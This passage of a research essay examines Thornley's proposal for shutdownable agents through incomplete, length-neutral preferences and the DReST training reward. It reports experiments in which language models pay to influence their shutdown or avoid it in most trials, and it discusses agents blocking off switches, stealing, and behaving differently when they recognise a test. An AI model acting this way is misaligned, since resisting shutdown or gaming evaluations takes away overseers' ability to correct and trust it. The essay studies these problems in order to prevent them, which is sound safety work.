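The two methods can also conflict. Suppose the agent has learned to rank a refund above a lamp and a lamp above credit, but a new policy in its prompt ranks credit above a lamp and a lamp above a refund. The agent might follow the policy on those two pairs but use its learned ranking to choose between credit and a refund, a pair the policy doesn't mention. Its choices would then form a cycle, although the learned ranking and the policy are each transitive. Russin and colleagues found part of this pattern in small transformers. When the prompt reversed a familiar ranking and the models answered without reasoning, they followed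 the old ranking on most pairs that the prompt didn't list.

Reasoning usually reduces the problem. Russin and colleagues tested language models on real-world orderings. When the prompt reversed the true order, more reasoning improved accuracy in 98 of 110 combinations of model and ordering. Prompt wording can also help. Geerts and colleagues told seven language models to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle, and the number line worked better for all but the smallest model.

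### Preferences with gaps

A designer who wants gaps in an agent's preferences needs the agent to extend its preferences along each chain without forming preferences between chains. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, studied a task with this structure, in which symbols form several separate chains. Small transformers learned to predict whether one symbol leads to another, and were then tested on pairs of symbols further apart than any in training.

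With chains of 30 symbols, the accuracy of networks that answered directly fell roughly with the square of the number of chains, while networks that first listed the symbols in a chain stayed accurate. But to learn chains twice as long, the networks that wrote lists needed about four times as many units per layer, compared with twice as many for networks that answered directly. "Unrelated" is a definite answer in this task, so the results don't show that an agent would choose stochastically between unrelated options.

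### Plans

In long tasks, the options are plans. If the shop's agent will handle ten complaints with three possible remedies each, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans to choose from, which form about 1.7 billion pairs. Training can cover only a tiny fraction of these pairs. If the agent values a plan by adding up scores for its steps, its preferences between plans will be transitive, but training on single complaints doesn't ensure that it values plans this way.

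Reliability is also harder to achieve over ten steps. An agent that takes each step of its favored plan with probability 0.99 completes the plan only 90% of the time. At a threshold of 0.95, it doesn't reliably choose that plan over anything, so it satisfies Behavioral Transitivity vacuously. To reach the threshold, it would need to take each step with a probability of about 0.995.

Reasoning ability also does not necessarily extend to longer problems. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned language models to judge logical statements, then tested them on statements with longer proofs than those in training. On the type of problem with the longest proofs, models that wrote out a proof first scored up to 50 percentage points lower than models that answered directly. The models that wrote proofs often failed to finish.

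### Models that recognize a test

A model might also behave differently when it can distinguish a test from ordinary use, even without any intention to deceive. If every training example has two labeled options and requires a single-letter answer, the model may learn to follow a ranking only for prompts in that format, much as Shah's networks relied on the digits.

An agent can be transitive both in tests and at work but follow a different ranking in each. Suppose it ranks refund over lamp over credit in tests, but credit over refund over lamp with customers. The shop then can't use the test results to predict what customers will get. An auditor can detect this by comparing the agent's work records with its test answers, provided that the same pairs come up in both. Disguising test questions as ordinary complaints would also help, but only as long as the model can't distinguish them from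 real ones.

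## Training preferences that are transitive but incomplete

Thornley's plan for keeping agents from resisting shutdown requires preferences that are transitive but incomplete. His 2024 theorems, and an earlier one that Nate Soares and colleagues published in 2015, assume that an agent's preferences are complete. Suppose an agent with complete preferences is exactly indifferent between shutdown today and shutdown tomorrow. If tomorrow's work becomes slightly more valuable, the agent prefers to keep running and has a reason to block its off switch, while if the work becomes slightly less valuable, the agent has a reason to seek shutdown. Thornley gives up completeness because designers could not realistically keep the two options exactly balanced in every situation.

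The *length* of a trajectory is the number of timesteps before shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, and no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

An agent that earns money for its user might have three possible trajectories: a short one that earns $3, a long one that earns $4, and a long one that earns $5. It always chooses the $5 trajectory over the $4 one, but chooses at random between the short trajectory and either long one. As shown earlier, such a pattern satisfies Behavioral Transitivity, but no utility function fits it.

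Adding more trajectories doesn't change this. If a POST agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, all three must have the same length, so the agent is transitive overall if it is transitive within each length. Its preferential gaps are also unusually insensitive to changes in the options. Thornley imagines someone who wavers between pistachio ice cream and mint with chocolate chips, but who would take the pistachio if the mint came with raisins. By contrast, no improvement or worsening, however large, gives a POST agent a preference between trajectories of different lengths.

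POST barely constrains what the agent prefers among trajectories of the same length. An agent that cares only about making paperclips can satisfy it, and Thornley argues that even this agent would allow shutdown. This is why he thinks POST is easier to train than good values.

### From trajectories to lotteries

A deployed agent can't be certain when shutdown will come, so it doesn't choose between trajectories of known length. Thornley argues that a competent agent gives every possible length some probability, whatever it does. If it gave a length zero probability, no later evidence could raise that probability, and it would accept a bet in which it lost everything if that length occurred and gained nothing otherwise.

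Suppose resisting shutdown gives a 1% chance of early shutdown and a 99% chance of late shutdown, and allowing it reverses these probabilities. Thornley calls these *same-length lotteries* because both give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths. A POST agent can have a preference between them, so it needn't choose randomly whether to resist.

Thornley wants to prove that POST agents have preferences only between same-length lotteries. For lotteries with no lengths in common, he assumes *Negative Dominance*: an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. POST rules out every such preference between outcomes, so the agent has no preference between the lotteries.

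Lotteries that share only some of their trajectory lengths are a harder case, and the first where the argument needs a condition like transitivity. Suppose option A is certain to earn $3 on a short trajectory. Option B has a 2/3 chance of earning $2 on a short trajectory and a 1/3 chance of earning $5 on a long one. A gives the better outcome two times in three, and otherwise the agent has no preference between the outcomes. It would be natural for the agent to prefer A.

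Thornley's condition of *Non-Arbitrariness* says that an agent with any preference between lotteries that share only some lengths must also have preferences in the clearest cases. There must be some probability below 1 that is high enough for the agent to prefer one option to another whenever it prefers the first option's outcome with at least that probability and never prefers the second's. Suppose that 2/3 is high enough, and consider six options whose outcomes depend on three equally likely states of the world:

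| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

In two of the three states, each option earns a dollar more than the next on a trajectory of the same length. In the remaining state, their trajectories differ in length. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E, and E to F. But it also prefers F to A, because F earns $4 instead of $3 in states 1 and 2. These preferences form a cycle, so an acyclic agent can't have them. By Non-Arbitrariness, it then has no preferences between lotteries that share only some lengths. The same argument works for probabilities closer to 1, using tables with more states.

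Thornley assumes acyclicity here, which Behavioral Transitivity implies. Non-Arbitrariness seems more doubtful, because a neural network could have a few stray preferences between such lotteries without having the general pattern that leads to the cycle. Designers may not have to rely on Non-Arbitrariness, since Thornley thinks the method for training POST can also train agents directly to satisfy the condition on lotteries.

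### Neutrality

Thornley also expects that competent agents won't spend resources to shift probability between options when they have no preference between them. Suppose a barista hands a coffee-fetching agent one of two identical cups at random. An agent that bribed the barista to favor the right-hand cup would waste its user's money, so ordinary training would discourage the bribe.

Applied to trajectory lengths, this gives *Neutrality*: the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths. More exactly, the agent always chooses one same-length lottery over another if it weakly prefers the first given each length and strictly prefers it given at least one, however likely each lottery makes each length.

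Suppose an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because allowing it yields one more paperclip than resisting does, whether shutdown comes early or late.

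This reasoning covers every case in which resisting shutdown sets back the agent's goals in this way. Thornley thinks that nearly all cases qualify, since an agent can't use the time and computation it spends resisting shutdown to pursue its goals. Maximality extends the result to larger menus, so a neutral agent that satisfies it never resists in these cases.

Thornley discusses some exceptions. The agent might build a factory on top of its only off switch because the site is convenient, which designers could guard against by installing several switches. A more difficult exception is an agent that would treat surviving an attempted shutdown as evidence of its own power. It might expect ten paperclips if it resists and survives, but only three if it allows shutdown and survives anyway. Neutrality doesn't determine which option it chooses. Thornley replies that such an agent would still put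 as few resources as possible into resisting, since surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, and that feeble attempts would probably fail.

### From Neutrality to expected utility

Neutrality leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose the money-earning agent can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next timestep if it is still running. The second option is worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late, so Neutrality doesn't determine what the agent will do.

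To settle such choices, Thornley derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*. He assumes that the agent's preferences among lotteries of any single length satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each length has its own utility function. The designers put these functions on a common scale by training the agent to be indifferent between particular lotteries, such as the pair described earlier that pay a dollar after early or late shutdown. Under Neutrality+, an agent choosing between two same-length lotteries always picks the one with the higher sum of expected utilities given each length. This sum is not weighted by the probabilities of the lengths.

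An example with two lengths shows how the proof works. Suppose X has a higher total than Y, but Y is better if the trajectory is long:

| Lottery | Utility if short | Utility if long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| A | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| A* | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Y | 2 | 8 | 10 |

We construct the lotteries A and A* for the proof, and both give each length a probability of 1/2. X and Y can give the lengths any positive probabilities.

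1. The agent prefers X to A by Neutrality, because X is better at both lengths.
2. It is indifferent between A and A*, because A* moves 6 units of utility from the short trajectory to the long one and the two scales match.
3. It prefers A* to Y by Neutrality.
4. Since it prefers X to A and is indifferent between A and A*, it prefers X to A*. Since it also prefers A* to Y, it prefers X to Y.

With more lengths, step 2 may take several moves. Thornley then needs a weak form of independence, under which two equally good lotteries that match in their probability of each length remain equally good when each is mixed with the same third lottery. He also needs indifference to be transitive to connect the moves.

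For step 4, Thornley assumes that weak preference is transitive. As shown earlier, this assumption follows from Behavioral Transitivity when the sweetening test defines indifference, so training for Behavioral Transitivity would be enough for every use of transitivity in both proofs.

The indifference in step 2 is harder to achieve. A language model whose choice rates shift gradually would have a gap between A and A*, so the chain would break there. The argument for Neutrality doesn't require indifference, so designers can rely on Neutrality more confidently than on Neutrality+.

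An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ behaves like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it is shut down, although its actual beliefs may be accurate. If a dollar has a utility of 1 on both short and long trajectories, investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. Designers can make the agent act as if early shutdown were unlikely by giving money less utility on short trajectories.

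An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ also ranks all same-length lotteries. Thornley expects a deployed agent to face only those, in which case its preferences would have no gaps among the options it meets. The gaps matter in training, where they lead the agent to ignore the probabilities of the lengths.

Even so, its preferences violate independence. Suppose X earns $1 on a short trajectory (probability 0.8) or $6 on a long one (0.2), while Y earns $1 on a short trajectory (0.2) or $5 on a long one (0.8). The agent prefers X because it earns as much as Y on a short trajectory and more on a long one. Now suppose each is mixed equally with Z, a long trajectory that earns $1 for certain. Given a long trajectory, the mixture with X earns $6 with probability 1/6, for an average of $1.83, and the mixture with Y earns $5 with probability 4/9, for an average of $2.78. The agent therefore prefers the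 mixture with Y.

This could be a problem, because Y is the kind of lottery an agent gets by resisting shutdown. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent gets Z. Before the toss, the agent would want to ensure that it gets Y if it doesn't get Z, perhaps by building a robot that will block the off switch. After the toss, it would choose X and allow shutdown. Thornley answers that building the robot uses resources, which is a reason not to build it. A neutral agent would also build the robot in whichever way used the fewest resources, even if people would notice and very likely shut the agent down early.

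### What Thornley would train

Thornley would train agents to satisfy POST and the indifferences that set the scales. He expects competent agents to satisfy most of the other conditions by default: Negative Dominance, acyclicity, Non-Arbitrariness, the refusal to give anything up for pointless shifts in probability, Maximality, transitivity of weak preference, and the weak form of independence. He says training could probably also remove cycles.

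This seems optimistic about transitivity, since ordinary training does little to make an agent's choices on separate occasions consistent with each other. A designer who relies on either proof should train and test for transitivity, as with POST.

### A reward that makes random choice optimal

POST requires an agent to choose at random between lengths, while ordinary rewards usually favor one of them. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, test a reward function called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST). The agent repeats the same task many times, and the reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length. In run number i, its reward is

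λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here, c is the value the agent achieved in the run, and m is the most it could have achieved at the length it chose. k is the number of available lengths, and n is the number of earlier runs that had the chosen length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers set it to 0.9.

Suppose there are two lengths and the first two runs were both long. If the third run is also long, the formula multiplies its reward by 0.9. If it is short, the multiplier is 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

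An agent that remembered its earlier runs could get the most reward by deterministically alternating between lengths. The designers therefore hide the history, so every run looks the same to the agent and it must choose the long trajectory with the same probability p each time. With two runs, the multiplier for the second is about 0.95 if the lengths match and 1.05 if they differ. They differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 1/2. Random choice is therefore the only optimal policy, which can't happen in a Markov decision process.

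Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for a series of two or more runs chooses all lengths equally often and does as well as possible at each. The proof relies on dividing by m, which designers of a realistic task may only be able to estimate. In one test, the researchers left out the division and varied one coin's value from a tenth of the other's to ten times the other's. The agents' choices remained random enough that they picked each length at least about 11% of the time.

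In the main experiment, an agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown by four timesteps. The researchers measure *neutrality* as the entropy of the agent's choice of trajectory length, which is 1 if the agent splits evenly between two lengths and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measure *usefulness* as the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Ten agents trained with DReST averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, while ten trained with ordinary rewards averaged 0.20 and 0.94.

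### Larger agents and language models

Those agents each learned a table of probabilities for a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 others. Neutrality on the new grids was 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, compared with 0 for networks trained on ordinary rewards. Usefulness was 0.74 with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 (PPO) and 0.64 (A2C) for networks trained on ordinary rewards. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the networks from overfitting to the training grids.

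They also fine-tuned language models. In October 2026, they found that the order of the options had partly driven their first results, making them look better than they should have. A model that always picks the first option seems to choose randomly between trajectory lengths if the order varies. They reran the experiments with larger models, shuffled options, and brief reasoning before each answer. The revised *Towards shutdownable agents* reports the new results.

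A typical training prompt asks the model to analyze a dataset. It can choose to be shut down after 50,000 timesteps with an analysis that scores 5 or 3, or after 100,000 timesteps with one that scores 9 or 7. A POST agent would choose at random between the options that score 5 and 9, and never choose those that score 3 or 7.

On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, the four models trained with DReST had neutrality between 0.65 and 0.88. The researchers estimated neutrality from only eight answers per prompt, so even a perfectly random chooser would score about 0.90. Models fine-tuned with ordinary rewards scored at most 0.06. Most of the randomness remained when the researchers looked only at answers to prompts that listed the options in the same order, so the options' order can't explain it this time.

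A harder test asked whether training on POST also produces Neutrality. In one prompt, the model has a 65% chance of early shutdown, with work that scores 3, and a 35% chance of late shutdown, with work that scores 9. It can spend time on a script that reduces the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, though it lowers the score at each length, so a neutral model would never choose it. In a follow-up test, paying to influence shutdown raised the expected score by a smaller amount, typically 0.4. The table shows how often the models paid:

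| Model | Main test: ordinary rewards | Main test: DReST | Small gain: ordinary rewards | Small gain: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST reduced these rates by 5 to 20 percentage points on the main test and by 17 to 27 points on the follow-up. General randomness can't fully explain this, because it would only push the rates toward 50%, and the rates for Qwen and Granite fell below 50%. The models still took the action 95% to 100% of the time when it improved the score for at least one length and lowered it for neither.

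The rates are still far from the 0% that Neutrality requires. If these models satisfied POST and the other conditions in Thornley's proof, they would never pay. Since they chose fairly randomly between lengths, one likely explanation is that they fail some other condition that he expects competent agents to satisfy. For example, they may be willing to pay to shift probability between outcomes even when they choose at random between those outcomes. More capable models might do better, but for now these results are a reason to train for Neutrality directly instead of relying on the proof.

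### Whether the experiments tested transitivity

None of these results tests transitivity across three options. Thornley and colleagues trained a separate agent for each grid. They describe agents that prefer a long trajectory with a $2 coin to a long one with a $1 coin, and that choose at random between either of these and a short trajectory with a $1 coin. But these choices come from different agents, so they don't show that any single agent has all three dispositions. The language models usually chose from four options at once, and the researchers didn't break these menus into pairs to look for chains of preferences.

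There is some indirect evidence that the DReST language models have transitive preferences within a length. Their usefulness was at least 0.99, so they almost always chose the higher of the two scores available at the length they picked. An agent that always does this has transitive preferences within each length. But the prompts stated the scores, so the models only had to compare numbers. A proper test would use three pieces of work of unstated quality, all with the same shutdown time, and offer every pair. It would also offer each piece against work with a different shutdown time, to check that the gaps in the agent's preferences remain.

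### Pressure to fill in the gaps

An agent with gaps in its preferences can lose money even if its preferences contain no cycle. Suppose the person from the earlier example, who wavers between the circus and accountancy at any salary from $50,000 to $70,000, is offered an accountancy job at $60,000. They may swap it for the circus, and then swap the circus for an accountancy job at $50,000. If they decide each swap by tossing a coin, they have a one-in-four chance of making both and ending up $10,000 a year worse off. The worry is that a capable AI system would notice this danger and protect itself by completing its preferences, including those between trajectories of different lengths.

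Thornley's answer is *resolute choice*, which means sticking to a plan. Gustafsson considers this kind of resoluteness irrational, but designers could still train agents to have it. The person can decide in advance never to accept $50,000 as an accountant after giving up $60,000 for the same job. This requires memory, but needn't conflict with DReST, which hides earlier runs from the agent while letting it remember earlier steps of the same run.

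In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell make a stronger case that gaps won't last. They treat an agent with gaps as a committee whose members can each veto a change, and argue that all members can gain by agreeing in advance which member gets its way in each situation.

A similar argument applies to POST agents. Suppose an agent will face one of two equally likely choices. In the first, a short trajectory earns $1 and a long one earns $5. In the second, the short one earns $5 and the long one earns $1. If the agent tosses a coin in both cases, it earns an average of $3 given either length. If it commits beforehand to the long trajectory in the first case and the short one in the second, it earns $5 given either length. Neutrality implies that it prefers to commit, and it then no longer makes the random choice between lengths that POST requires.

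Thornley can reply that a deployed agent won't face choices between trajectories of known length, so it will have no such coin tosses to replace. But because its preferences violate independence, it has similar reasons to bind itself in advance or alter its preferences. He argues that changing its own preferences would be difficult for an AI system and take a lot of resources, and that a neutral agent would use as few resources as possible to make the change, so humans would probably notice it.

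Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answers Wentworth and Lorell more directly, with a rule for choosing plans that keeps an agent from ending up with something worse, by its own preferences, than another plan would have given it. The agent can follow this rule without filling in its preference gaps, so the rule is a good answer to the charge that agents with gaps are bound to waste resources. It is less reassuring about the agent in the example above, which would gain by committing itself even though nobody is exploiting it. The DReST experiments provide no evidence on this question, because the models had no opportunity to commit to a plan or change their preferences.

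### The cost in performance

Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem, including this one, impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse. An example from Thornley shows how this could happen. An agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next timestep. Early shutdown is 99% likely if it steals and 1% likely if it works. Working therefore earns $100 on average, and stealing earns $3. But the neutral agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late.

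Thornley accepts that neutral agents will be reckless in this way, but replies that humans can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, so that working becomes the better option at each length. This is a reasonable answer for mistakes that people can tolerate once. He also points out that neutral agents needn't be careless about every danger. A neutral robot will wait for traffic to clear before crossing a road, because being hit by a car doesn't count as shutdown and would reduce how much the robot can achieve before shutdown.

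The experiments do little to answer Thorstad. DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as ordinary ones, and Thornley and colleagues take this as evidence that the tax is small. But they measure usefulness relative to the length an agent chooses, so the measure ignores what the agent loses by choosing a length with a lower score. In the dataset example, a model that splits evenly between the analyses that score 5 and 9 averages 7, and a model that always takes the longer time scores 9, yet both have a usefulness of 1. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and plan to test ordinary usefulness separately.

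Whether this training is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it, and Thorstad thinks there is little evidence of a catastrophic problem. He discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions explained how to carry out the shutdown.

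These results support Thorstad's view that much of the observed resistance comes from unclear instructions. They are less relevant to the agents that worry Thornley, which understand an instruction to shut down and have goals that give them a reason to ignore it. For those agents, a moderate loss of performance could well be worth accepting, but nobody yet knows how large the loss would be.
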